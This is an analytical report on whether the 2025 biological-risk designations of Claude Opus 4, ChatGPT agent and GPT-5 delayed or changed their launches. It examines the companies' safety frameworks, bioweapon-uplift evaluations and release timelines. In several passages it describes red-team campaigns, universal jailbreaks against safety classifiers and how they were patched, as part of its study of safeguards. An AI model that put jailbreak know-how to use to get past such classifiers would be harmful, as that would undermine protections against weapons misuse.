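# Whether the 2025 biological-risk designations delayed or changed the launches of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

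## The three designations and what would count as a changed launch

Between May and August 2025, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released three products under special protections against the making of biological weapons. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable language model. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses websites, runs code and carries out long tasks for users. On 7 August, it released GPT-5, a family of models in which a slower "thinking" model, gpt-5-thinking, handles the harder questions. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under its baseline protections. ChatGPT agent was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in biological and chemical capability, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

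Here, a "designation" is a company's decision to treat a model as needing its heightened biological safeguards, whether or not anyone has shown that the model crosses the danger threshold. All three designations were precautions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied Opus 4, says the company had not determined that the model needed the protections but could not rule it out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) say the company had no "definitive evidence" that either model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but chose to act as if it could.

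The designations may have changed the launch dates, kept some customers out or removed features. Or all three products may have launched as planned, with more filtering and monitoring. Both companies had promised, in rules they wrote themselves, to hold back a dangerous model until adequate protection was in place, so the launches are early evidence of what a company gives up by making such a promise.

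### Anthropic's rule: prove that the model is safely below the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, links a model's measured capabilities to tiers of safeguards that the company must have in place. Version 2.2 governed Opus 4. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July 2026 is version 3.4. AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2, was the baseline for every earlier Anthropic model. ASL-3 adds stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without any safeguards.

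Anthropic's trigger for biological risk is the CBRN-3 threshold, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic science or engineering education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Anthropic defines "significantly" by comparing an attacker who has full access to the model with one who has only the online resources of 2023. Both have funding and up to a year to work, but start without specialist expertise. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It also keeps a more specific list of worrying capabilities, which it treats as sensitive, so outsiders cannot check a model against it.

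The burden of proof falls on the side of caution. When a new model is notably more capable than the last one that Anthropic tested in full, the company must make an affirmative case that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. For that case Anthropic has to:

- map the plausible routes to harm;
- run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- try to draw out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would;
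- forecast how much further training and better prompting might add before the next round of tests.

If the case fails, Anthropic must act as though the model had passed the threshold. It then upgrades to ASL-3 and checks separately that the model does not need the stricter ASL-4. Anthropic foresaw that there might be "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company cannot rule out the risk.

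Under ASL-3, Anthropic must show that its deployed system withstands persistent attempts at misuse. It has to layer its defences, have testers attack them, monitor use and repair breaches quickly. It must also strongly protect the model's weights against theft by most attackers, though not by state programmes that specifically target the company. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has met the standard, and they share the decision with the board before going ahead. Anthropic sets no fixed pass mark for the attack tests, explaining that a sensible one would depend on how well it monitors use and how fast it can respond to a breach.

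Under Anthropic's policy, unfinished safeguards need not postpone a launch. If Anthropic cannot put ASL-3 in place immediately, its two decision-makers may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance but are quicker or simpler to build. Examples include blocking the model's responses, switching to a less capable model in one subject area, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. Where several options are safe enough, Anthropic commits to choosing the one that changes the customer's experience least. It withdraws the model from use, or deletes the weights if the problem is security, only if interim measures also fail, which it expected to be rare. It must also pause the training of comparable or stronger models until the ASL-3 security standard is in place. On this reading, a designation would delay a launch only if neither the full safeguards nor interim measures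 could be ready in time.

### OpenAI's rule: a judgement about the evidence as a whole

OpenAI's counterpart is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A higher level, Critical, concerns novel threats and would require OpenAI to halt development.

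High and CBRN-3 describe much the same danger but use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, so some assistance could count as new under OpenAI's test but not under Anthropic's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also points out that OpenAI's definition leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% or 100% of novices, which gives a company considerable room to place a model on whichever side of the line it wants.

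For each model that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests with pre-set scores that indicate the model may have crossed the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. The finding takes the scores into account but rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's default, under which failure to prove a model safe is enough for a designation. OpenAI's framework therefore permitted the two precautionary designations of July and August, but it is hard to argue that it required them.

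Once a model counts as High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model externally. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Security controls must be in place earlier, during development. If the Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards inadequate, it can request more testing, recommend stronger safeguards or propose different conditions of deployment, and it aims to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. The group has no veto. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, which the board may reverse. The LessWrong critique found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. This directly affects launch dates because, without a numerical threshold for "sufficient",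 those who want to launch and those who want to wait can both claim to be following the rule.

OpenAI was more explicit than Anthropic about how a High designation might affect a product. A month before it released ChatGPT agent, it wrote in the post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its process could mean "delaying a release, limiting who can use the model, or turning off certain features". For biology, it named only safeguards to keep users from gaining expert capabilities.

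### The machinery and the documents

Much of the protection around these models consists of classifiers, which are separate models that check what users type and what the main model writes, and block exchanges in a forbidden category. Anthropic built its classifiers by sorting uses into a prohibited group, a clearly permissible group and a middle group that might be innocent but touches on its threat models. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. Classifiers require extra computation and sometimes block legitimate questions.

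A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work reliably across most questions in a domain. This is because, according to the biosecurity specialists it consulted, making a weapon is a long process, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks, so an attacker would need help repeatedly. A jailbreak that extracts one fact, such as the formula of the nerve agent sarin, provides little that a search engine would not.

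To measure what a model can do, testers need a version that does not refuse, because a refusal would look like ignorance. The company trains this version, called a helpful-only model, to answer everything. Even then, the test results give only a lower bound on the model's abilities. OpenAI cautioned that other prompts, more training or longer runs could bring out abilities that its own tests had missed.

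Most of the published results appear in system cards, the safety reports that companies issue with their models. A card typically describes the model and its safeguards and gives its scores on safety and capability tests. It is the fullest record available of most launches, but the company selling the model writes the card and chooses what to include.

### Four effects on a launch

To distinguish the possible effects, suppose a company plans to release a model to every paying subscriber on 1 March, with a tool for designing DNA sequences. In January, it gives the model a biological-risk designation.

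**Delay** means that the company releases the model later than planned. For example, it might plan to release a model at the end of February but wait until 29 March because testers are still finding universal jailbreaks.

**Access restriction** means fewer eligible users. The model arrives on 1 March, but only subscribers who have verified their identity can use it.

**Scope change** means fewer features. Every subscriber gets the model on the planned day, and the DNA tool is missing.

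**Added safeguards** don't change the launch date, the users or the features. A new classifier checks each exchange and blocks the few that concern weapons.

One launch can show several of these at once, and the boundaries between them are somewhat blurred. When a classifier blocks a virologist's ordinary laboratory question, the virologist loses part of the product, however the company describes the block. It seems best to count such blocks as added safeguards if they cover a narrow range of content, and as a scope change if they remove a recognisable use of the model. Trusted access also complicates the classification, because it gives vetted users, such as biodefence laboratories, a less restricted version that restores some of what the safeguards block for everyone else.

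A late or reduced product is evidence about the designation only if something connects the two, because companies also postpone releases over bugs or a shortage of computing power and leave out features for reasons unrelated to biology. Safeguards described as "added" must also be compared with those already in place. By June 2025 OpenAI had put early versions of its biological safeguards on o3, an existing model that it placed below the High threshold. ChatGPT agent's designation in July did not create any classifier that was already running on o3 in June, though it may have made that classifier stricter.

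### Why a delay would be hard to see

The most direct evidence of a delay would be the launch date each company planned before it made its designation, but those dates are private. Without them, outsiders cannot calculate how late a launch was. A release that looks punctual may be weeks behind an internal schedule, and a long gap before a launch does not show that the company spent that time on safety work.

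Early preparation makes it even harder to tell whether a designation affected a launch. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Opus 4, Anthropic decided to build enhanced protections for its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found that the model needed them. It explained in its launch announcement that it wanted to develop, test and refine the protections before it depended on them. Similarly, under OpenAI's framework, the company starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. If a company follows this practice well, its classifiers will be ready when the designation comes, and there will be no visible delay. The safety work may still have taken engineers away from other projects, or the schedule may have included time for it from the start.

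Safeguards also carry over from one product to the next. OpenAI expected most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those built for earlier releases. GPT-5 came out three weeks after ChatGPT agent, under the same designation, so any time the biological protections took may have been spent mostly on ChatGPT agent or on earlier work.

The published rules do not exclude the possibility that the readiness of safeguards influenced the decision to designate. A company finds it easier to declare a model potentially dangerous when the required protections are already finished, because the declaration then causes little disruption. If readiness did influence the decision, we would expect launches to be on time, and they would reveal little about what either company would have done with a model that crossed the risk threshold while its safeguards were still months from completion.

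## What the companies' records say about how the designations were made

Both companies published their biology test results alongside their reasons for each designation, so outsiders can check whether the results support the reasons. The support is strongest for Claude Opus 4, which scored well above its predecessor, and weakest for GPT-5, which scored about the same as o3, an older OpenAI model that the company had not designated.

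### Claude Opus 4: too close to rule out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes two kinds of danger test. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model falls below a threshold, because a model that misses the target score can't yet do the dangerous thing. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, which takes consistent success on harder tasks and usually a trial with human participants. Anthropic put most of its effort into rule-out tests, which fits a policy that demands proof of safety. A capable model was therefore much more likely to end up "not cleared" than "shown to be dangerous".

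The procedure also favoured caution. Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in the model's training, including some helpful-only versions, and compiled all their scores for its decision-makers. A worrying result from one snapshot would count even if the released model didn't repeat it. One internal team wrote the report and a second team criticised it before the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided.

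In the test closest to the CBRN-3 question, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The participants were outside contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% (±13 points) and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13 points), which is 2.53 times as much. In the previous round of tests, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53. All the participants made critical errors.

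Anthropic had judged beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. This seems right given such small groups, since the ends of the two published ranges allow a ratio anywhere from about 1.3 to about 6.3.

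However, no group could have reached the upper threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two scores. The trial could therefore have cleared Opus 4 or left its status open, but it couldn't have shown that the model was over the threshold.

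A second set of results was more alarming. Anthropic gave the model two long virology tasks, developed with Deloitte and two specialist organisations, SecureBio and Signature Science. The model had to work through the stages of obtaining a pathogen on its own, using software tools. A score under 50% would rule ASL-3 out, a score over 80% would rule it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the rule-in threshold, and 72% on the second. Anthropic wrote that these scores increased its concern, but it did not treat the first as settling the matter. One reason not to is that both scores count a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, which overstates how much the model would help a novice who can't tell which attempt is correct.

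The human judgements were mixed too. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days and saw substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testing partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic cited this remark, along with the higher scores, when it activated ASL-3, but published no measurements showing what the difference was.

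All of these tests concern biology. Anthropic relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes to assess chemical weapons risks, and on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to assess nuclear and radiological risks. It doesn't publish the results of that partnership.

Anthropic's stated conclusion, that it could neither confirm nor rule out the need for ASL-3, matched this evidence fairly closely. The company was still evaluating the model and might return to its baseline protections if ASL-3 proved unnecessary. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, sounded slightly more worried in public, though he too was describing a risk that Anthropic could not exclude. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes him as saying "our modeling suggests that this might be possible" about someone trying to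 synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous influenza with the model's help.

### ChatGPT agent: small gains that add up

OpenAI justified its first High designation by citing an "incremental improvement" over models that were "already on the cusp" of High capability. The company argued that recent gains might each look minor but could together bring a model to the threshold.

The gains were small. On 350 virology questions with text and images, the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models. On questions about correcting faulty laboratory protocols, it scored highest of the models tested but below the 42% median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about tacit knowledge, meaning practical know-how that is rarely written down, every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th percentile of expert scores, but none reached the experts' consensus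 score of 80%.

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group then tested a helpful-only version by hand. They found it about as good as o3 on tasks that didn't require finding and combining many sources, and better on tasks that did. They thought this ability to gather sources gave the agent some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

The clearest quantitative evidence for the designation comes from World-Class Biology, a very difficult SecureBio test written by highly experienced biologists. SecureBio picked ten questions that require a thorough literature search, for example because the answer appears in only one publication. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

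This is weak evidence of a general advance. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right by luck about one time in twenty. More importantly, SecureBio chose questions that o3 typically got wrong, to find out whether the agent could answer them, and this guaranteed a low score for o3. On the full range of World-Class Biology questions that SecureBio used a few weeks later, o3 scored 44%.

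Elsewhere the agent showed little or no advantage. Like o3, it failed the hard questions from SecureBio's main virology test. It did worse than o3 on two other tests, apparently because the product changed during testing and began answering after a few seconds instead of working through long chains of searches. These scores may understate what the agent could do. SecureBio also found that, in a task about obtaining a pathogen, the agent avoided a common error that had tended to make earlier models fail.

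OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It performed at about expert level when answering questions and less well when operating tools. The experts saw substantial potential for it to help people, especially graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience.

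High capability, however, concerns novices. The experts thought that an inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still need practical skill and critical judgement. The model gave some wrong details that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who kept trying. Seven people's impressions after a few hours can't establish how common or how successful such novices would be, and OpenAI did not claim that they could.

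A company that compares each model only with the one before, and finds no notable difference each time, could move from a harmless model to a dangerous one without designating any of them. OpenAI's definition already avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline for help, the tools available in 2021. Against that baseline, o3 and ChatGPT agent offered nearly the same total help on most tests, so an argument for designating the agent based on accumulated help would support designating o3 almost as well.

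OpenAI had not done so. The best defence of drawing the line between the two products is that the agent is better at gathering scattered sources. But OpenAI relied instead on the accumulation of small steps, and did not say how large their total had to be.

### What the novice quiz can and cannot show

The ChatGPT agent card also contains an experiment with novices, which OpenAI placed among its tests of safeguards. The experiment examined whether novices could extract dangerous help from a pre-release version of the product despite the protections OpenAI was preparing for launch, so it was not a direct test of the High threshold.

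OpenAI first checked the method with experienced testers who had no biosafety background. A vendor then recruited contractors trained in scientific and technical fields other than biology. Each person practiced with ChatGPT agent for at least a day, then took two one-hour quizzes. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and the agent for only one. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. Graders could award partial credit for specific and complete answers.

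| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. OpenAI calls 0.6 a large effect, although by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Judging from the published margins, 0.6 would have meant a gain of about 14 percentage points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz.

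The company then tested whether the true effect exceeded 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. These high values are evidence against a large effect, fairly strong for anthrax and borderline for abrin. If the true effect on the abrin quiz were exactly 0.6, about 95% of studies like this one would find a bigger gain than OpenAI found, and for anthrax the figure would be about 99%. In the more familiar test for any effect at all, a high p-value would mean only that the study found nothing conclusive.

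The agent may still have helped. The abrin scores rose by nearly six points, about a quarter of the typical spread, but the study was too small to tell whether a gain of that size was real. Even a modest improvement could matter if many people tried, or if it came at a step where attackers usually fail.

The safeguards were on during the test, which is the bigger limitation for judging the designation. Low scores could mean that the model had little useful knowledge, or that it had a great deal and the safeguards blocked it. To tell which, OpenAI would have needed a third condition in which novices used a helpful-only version of the model. The written quiz also left out laboratory work, as OpenAI partly acknowledged when it called the exercise an imperfect proxy for real conditions.

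The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, lists only one human uplift trial, Anthropic's planning study on Opus 4, and none for OpenAI. "Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains by using the model. The quiz study doesn't really fill this gap, because it measured the uplift from a product with safeguards. When OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent, its published case contained expert opinion and model scores but no measurement of how much an unrestricted version helps a novice.

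### GPT-5: readiness for the next update

OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of High capability and that the company was applying the designation mainly to ensure "organizational readiness for future updates", which might make the model more capable.

SecureBio's tests support the first half of this claim. Each model answered sets of difficult biology questions ten times, and the models' average scores were close.

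| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | not given |

Longer tasks gave similar results. Comparing helpful-only versions, SecureBio found GPT-5 slightly stronger than o3 on one task, slightly weaker on two and almost identical on the fourth. Its specialists also questioned GPT-5 by hand and judged it broadly similar to o3. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3 on a new set of questions about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, while o3 still had the top score on tacit knowledge.

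GPT-5 was no more dangerous than o3 on these measures, but that is not reassuring in itself, because o3 may already have crossed the threshold. The table also shows that both models scored far above human experts on questions tailored to those experts' fields, and OpenAI's phrase "on the cusp" does not rule out that o3 had already crossed it.

By citing "organizational readiness", OpenAI was preparing for a later version that might cross the threshold, whereas its accumulation argument was that the current model might already have crossed it through a series of small steps. Anthropic reasoned similarly after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it decided to protect its next model whatever the tests showed. The approach was also practical, because OpenAI could expect to update GPT-5 repeatedly and would not want to introduce new protections partway through. But by this reasoning, almost any flagship model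 released that summer would have received the designation unless it was clearly weaker than o3.

### Evidence that came later

All the scores above measure text, but making a weapon is mostly physical work. About three weeks after Opus 4 launched, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests show how much a model would help an amateur develop a bioweapon. Anthropic had admitted some of the same uncertainty, saying it didn't know how important hands-on skill was relative to theory or how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world.

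The best evidence so far comes from a randomised laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attempted a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants got safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols or help from other people, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

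The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so there was no sign of an advantage. But with nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large difference.

Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The largest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of them succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference just short of conventional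 statistical significance. Assembling DNA went worse, because the models often supplied incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

It would be a mistake to rely on a comparison between the top of that range, 2.62, and Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk.

The estimate applies to a single task, and small advantages can multiply over a long project. The trial lasted eight weeks, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns a funded attacker with up to a year. The trial also tested that summer's models as a group, so its results can't show how much any one of the three designated products would have helped.

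Even so, the trial is some evidence against a large effect. If these models had turned novices into competent virologists, the participants would probably have finished the sequence more than 5% of the time. The result fits the view that the models of mid-2025 gave real but modest help, and that both companies were right not to claim proof of more. The companies could not have known this when they decided, because Hong and colleagues published in February 2026.

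It is unclear whether Anthropic later determined that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. In August 2025 it released an updated version, Claude Opus 4.1, and the contents of the *Claude 4.1 System Card* list tests to rule out ASL-4 and "additional ASL-3 automated evaluations". Tests to rule out ASL-4 accompany an ASL-3 release, so Anthropic had probably not returned to its baseline protections. But ruling out ASL-4 does not establish whether Opus 4 had needed ASL-3.

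### Measured capability or a decision to be cautious

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but left it under the baseline protections because it had lower biology scores. Scores therefore affected Anthropic's decision, even though the company had decided in advance to prepare protections for its most advanced model. The designation was also precautionary. Opus 4's result in the planning trial was below the company's own limit, but Anthropic designated it anyway because its policy required showing that a model was safe enough to go without the added protections.

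The same comparison gives a different result for OpenAI, whose undesignated o3 roughly matched ChatGPT agent on most biology tests and matched GPT-5 on nearly all of them. Capability explains why OpenAI was worried about this whole generation of models, but not why it made its first designation in July, with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI made that choice out of caution, and said almost as much about GPT-5. The published scores would have equally supported designating o3 at its release in April or waiting for the first GPT-5 update that showed a clear gain.

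## Launch dates and the preparation that preceded them

Because the companies' internal schedules are private, the simplest sign of a delay would be a missed public date. Both gave some indication of their plans. Anthropic had booked a large event for the day it released Opus 4, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been talking about GPT-5's timing for six months.

| Product | Earlier public indication | Release | Reason given for a change |
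|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Conference announced on 3 April for 22 May, with no model named | 22 May | The conference took place as planned |
| ChatGPT agent | None in OpenAI's system card | 17 July | None in the card |
| GPT-5 | "Months" (February), then "a few months" (April), then probably summer (June) | 7 August | A better model, difficult integration and computing capacity |

### Opus 4 and the conference of 22 May

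On 3 April 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced its first developer conference, Code with Claude, to be held in San Francisco on 22 May with workshops, sessions with its executives and a look at its product roadmap. It asked developers to apply for the 500 places by 10 April and said it would notify them by 17 April. Anthropic had therefore set the date seven weeks ahead, and moving it would have been awkward.

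The model's release date wasn't necessarily fixed too, because Anthropic could have held a conference about its existing tools and released Opus 4 later. By the last days, at least, it had timed the launch closely. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, TIME published an article about Opus 4 before Anthropic had announced the model, took it down, and restored it at 9:45 a.m. Pacific time with a time stamp three hours earlier. The post suggests that someone may have mixed up time zones. An article prepared for a particular hour suggests that Anthropic had given the magazine a launch time in advance.

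Claude Opus 4 launched on schedule, but that doesn't rule out a delay, because Anthropic may have decided to add safeguards before it chose the launch date of 22 May. If so, it may have allowed time for them in the schedule, and Opus 4 might have come out sooner without them. If it chose the date first, the safeguards had to be ready by then, and Anthropic judged that they were. Anthropic decided to add them some time after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, but it describes the timing only as "in the lead up to" the Opus 4 release, which fits either order.

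Earlier public statements provide little evidence about whether the biological-risk designation delayed Opus 4. In an interview in early 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a model larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet would arrive in a small number of unspecified "time units". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reported that Anthropic had first planned Opus 3.5 for 2024, but that Amodei later said only that it would come "at some point". The article treated this as part of an industry-wide pattern of delays in building large models. The next Opus model Anthropic released was Opus 4, months later than the 2024 plan for its top tier, but there is no public evidence that biological risk caused the delay.

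The precautionary designation may even have saved time, if the safeguards were closer to completion than the evaluation. Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, and it was still evaluating Opus 4 on the day of the launch. Treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model allowed Anthropic to release it without first determining whether it had crossed the threshold. This is an inference from the policy and the state of the tests, and Anthropic did not give speed as a reason.

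### GPT-5's change of plan in April

Altman first gave a rough schedule for GPT-5 on 12 February 2025, when he posted on X that OpenAI would release GPT-4.5 within weeks and GPT-5 within months. He said GPT-5 would incorporate o3, which OpenAI no longer intended to sell as a separate model.

On 4 April, Altman said OpenAI would release o3 separately after all, in a couple of weeks, and GPT-5 in a few months. He said there were several reasons and named three: OpenAI had found that it could make GPT-5 much better than it first thought, it was having more trouble than expected combining everything smoothly, and it wanted enough computing capacity for the demand it predicted. In June, he said on OpenAI's podcast that GPT-5 would probably come that summer. On 19 July, he wrote that it was coming soon.

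GPT-5 launched four months after the April post, roughly when Altman had said it would, so the only publicly announced change to its schedule was the one in April. None of the reasons he gave for that change concerned biology. He did not claim that his list was complete, so biological risk could have been another reason. But OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, less than two weeks after the post, without a biological-risk designation. It would be odd for a company to delay one model over biological risk while bringing forward another that later scored similarly on biology tests.

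The April postponement, though made for other reasons, also spared OpenAI what might have been the hardest test of its framework. If GPT-5 had launched in May, for example, the company would not yet have completed a High launch, and its new safeguards might not have been ready. OpenAI would then have had to postpone its flagship, release it under interim limits or argue that it was below the threshold. By August, the same safeguards were already running on ChatGPT agent.

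### What the record shows about ChatGPT agent's date

The ChatGPT agent system card gives no planned release date, so the best public evidence of the schedule is its account of testing, which was still changing the product shortly before release. FAR.AI, a safety research group, attacked the safeguards for 40 hours over two weeks. Sixteen specialists with doctorates tried to extract dangerous answers from a pre-release version, and 16 of their submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI patched the system to address some of the 16 and decided on review that its policy allowed the content in the rest.

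The card doesn't say whether these fixes delayed the release, though a launch team might well wait a few days for them. OpenAI was evidently willing to launch before outside testers had checked every fix. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched them all, but the card, published on launch day, lists sharing the updated system with the testers as a future step.

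### When the safeguard work began

Launch dates give only the end of the process. Both companies had started building the protections long before they designated anything.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Describes a rule that two people must approve access to model weights | |
| September 2023 | Publishes the first RSP, which defines ASL-3 | |
| 2024 | Runs its first bounty for jailbreaks of the classifiers; publishes research on rapid repair | "More than a year" of biological and chemical work begins by July |
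| January 2025 | Publishes the classifier method | |
| After 24 February 2025 | Decides to protect its next top model in advance | |
| April to June 2025 | Tests the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet; launches Opus 4 on 22 May | Releases o3, later adds early safeguards to it, and publishes its biology post in June |
| July and August 2025 | | Launches ChatGPT agent, then reuses its monitors for GPT-5 |

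The classifiers that guard Opus 4 come from *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper that Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic released in January 2025 after thousands of hours of attempted attacks. The method for repairing a breach, which generates many variations of a known jailbreak and trains a classifier to block them, dates from a 2024 paper. Anthropic therefore already had the basic technique when it decided to protect its next model, but it still had to make the classifiers usable in a product. It says that between research and production it greatly reduced the number of harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and that they added only moderate computing costs.

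Much of this work did not require Opus 4. A classifier is separate from the model it protects, so Anthropic could attach the new classifiers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and pay outside researchers to attack them before the launch. The researchers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic identified fixes. Because Anthropic could develop the safeguards and the model at the same time, the safeguards would delay the launch only if they took longer to finish than the model.

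Parts of the ASL-3 package were still at an early stage on launch day. The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, although Anthropic's threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, to make it hard to remove stolen weights unnoticed, but it called these limits "preliminary". It expected the first version of the package to be imperfect and hoped to "learn, iterate, and debug" after release. Anthropic may have judged these protections sufficient for the risk, and the standard does not require perfection, but the company still had some freedom to meet a launch date by starting with narrower protection and improving it later.

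The history of OpenAI's preparations is less detailed. Its cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 both say that the safeguards build on "more than a year" of work on biological and chemical risk. Counting back from July 2025, that work began no later than July 2024. But it may have included developing tests of dangerous knowledge as well as building defences, so we can't tell how long the monitors took. In its June 2025 post on biology, OpenAI described its preparations and warned that they might require delaying a release. The ChatGPT agent card says that government testers first attacked o3, which was guarded by an earlier version of the defences, and that OpenAI improved those defences over four rounds. OpenAI used o3 as a stand-in for a future product, much as Anthropic used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

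OpenAI had already built most of the protections for GPT-5. It reused the monitoring models from ChatGPT agent and did not retest them separately. But it had additional work to do because GPT-5 was the first High model it offered to outside developers, and it had outside experts attack the complete system. This work could have affected GPT-5's launch date, but a delay to ChatGPT agent is more likely because that launch depended on protections OpenAI was still revising.

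### The July labels on GPT-5

In the GPT-5 card's table of SecureBio's results, OpenAI labels one version "gpt-5-thinking July 13" and another "gpt-5-thinking-helpful-only July 26". Those dates are 25 and 12 days before the launch.

The two labels belong to different models, only the first of which had its refusal training, so the 13 days between them can't be read as a period of improvement. The later model scored lower on three of the five question sets that SecureBio gave both versions in text or images, and about the same on the other two.

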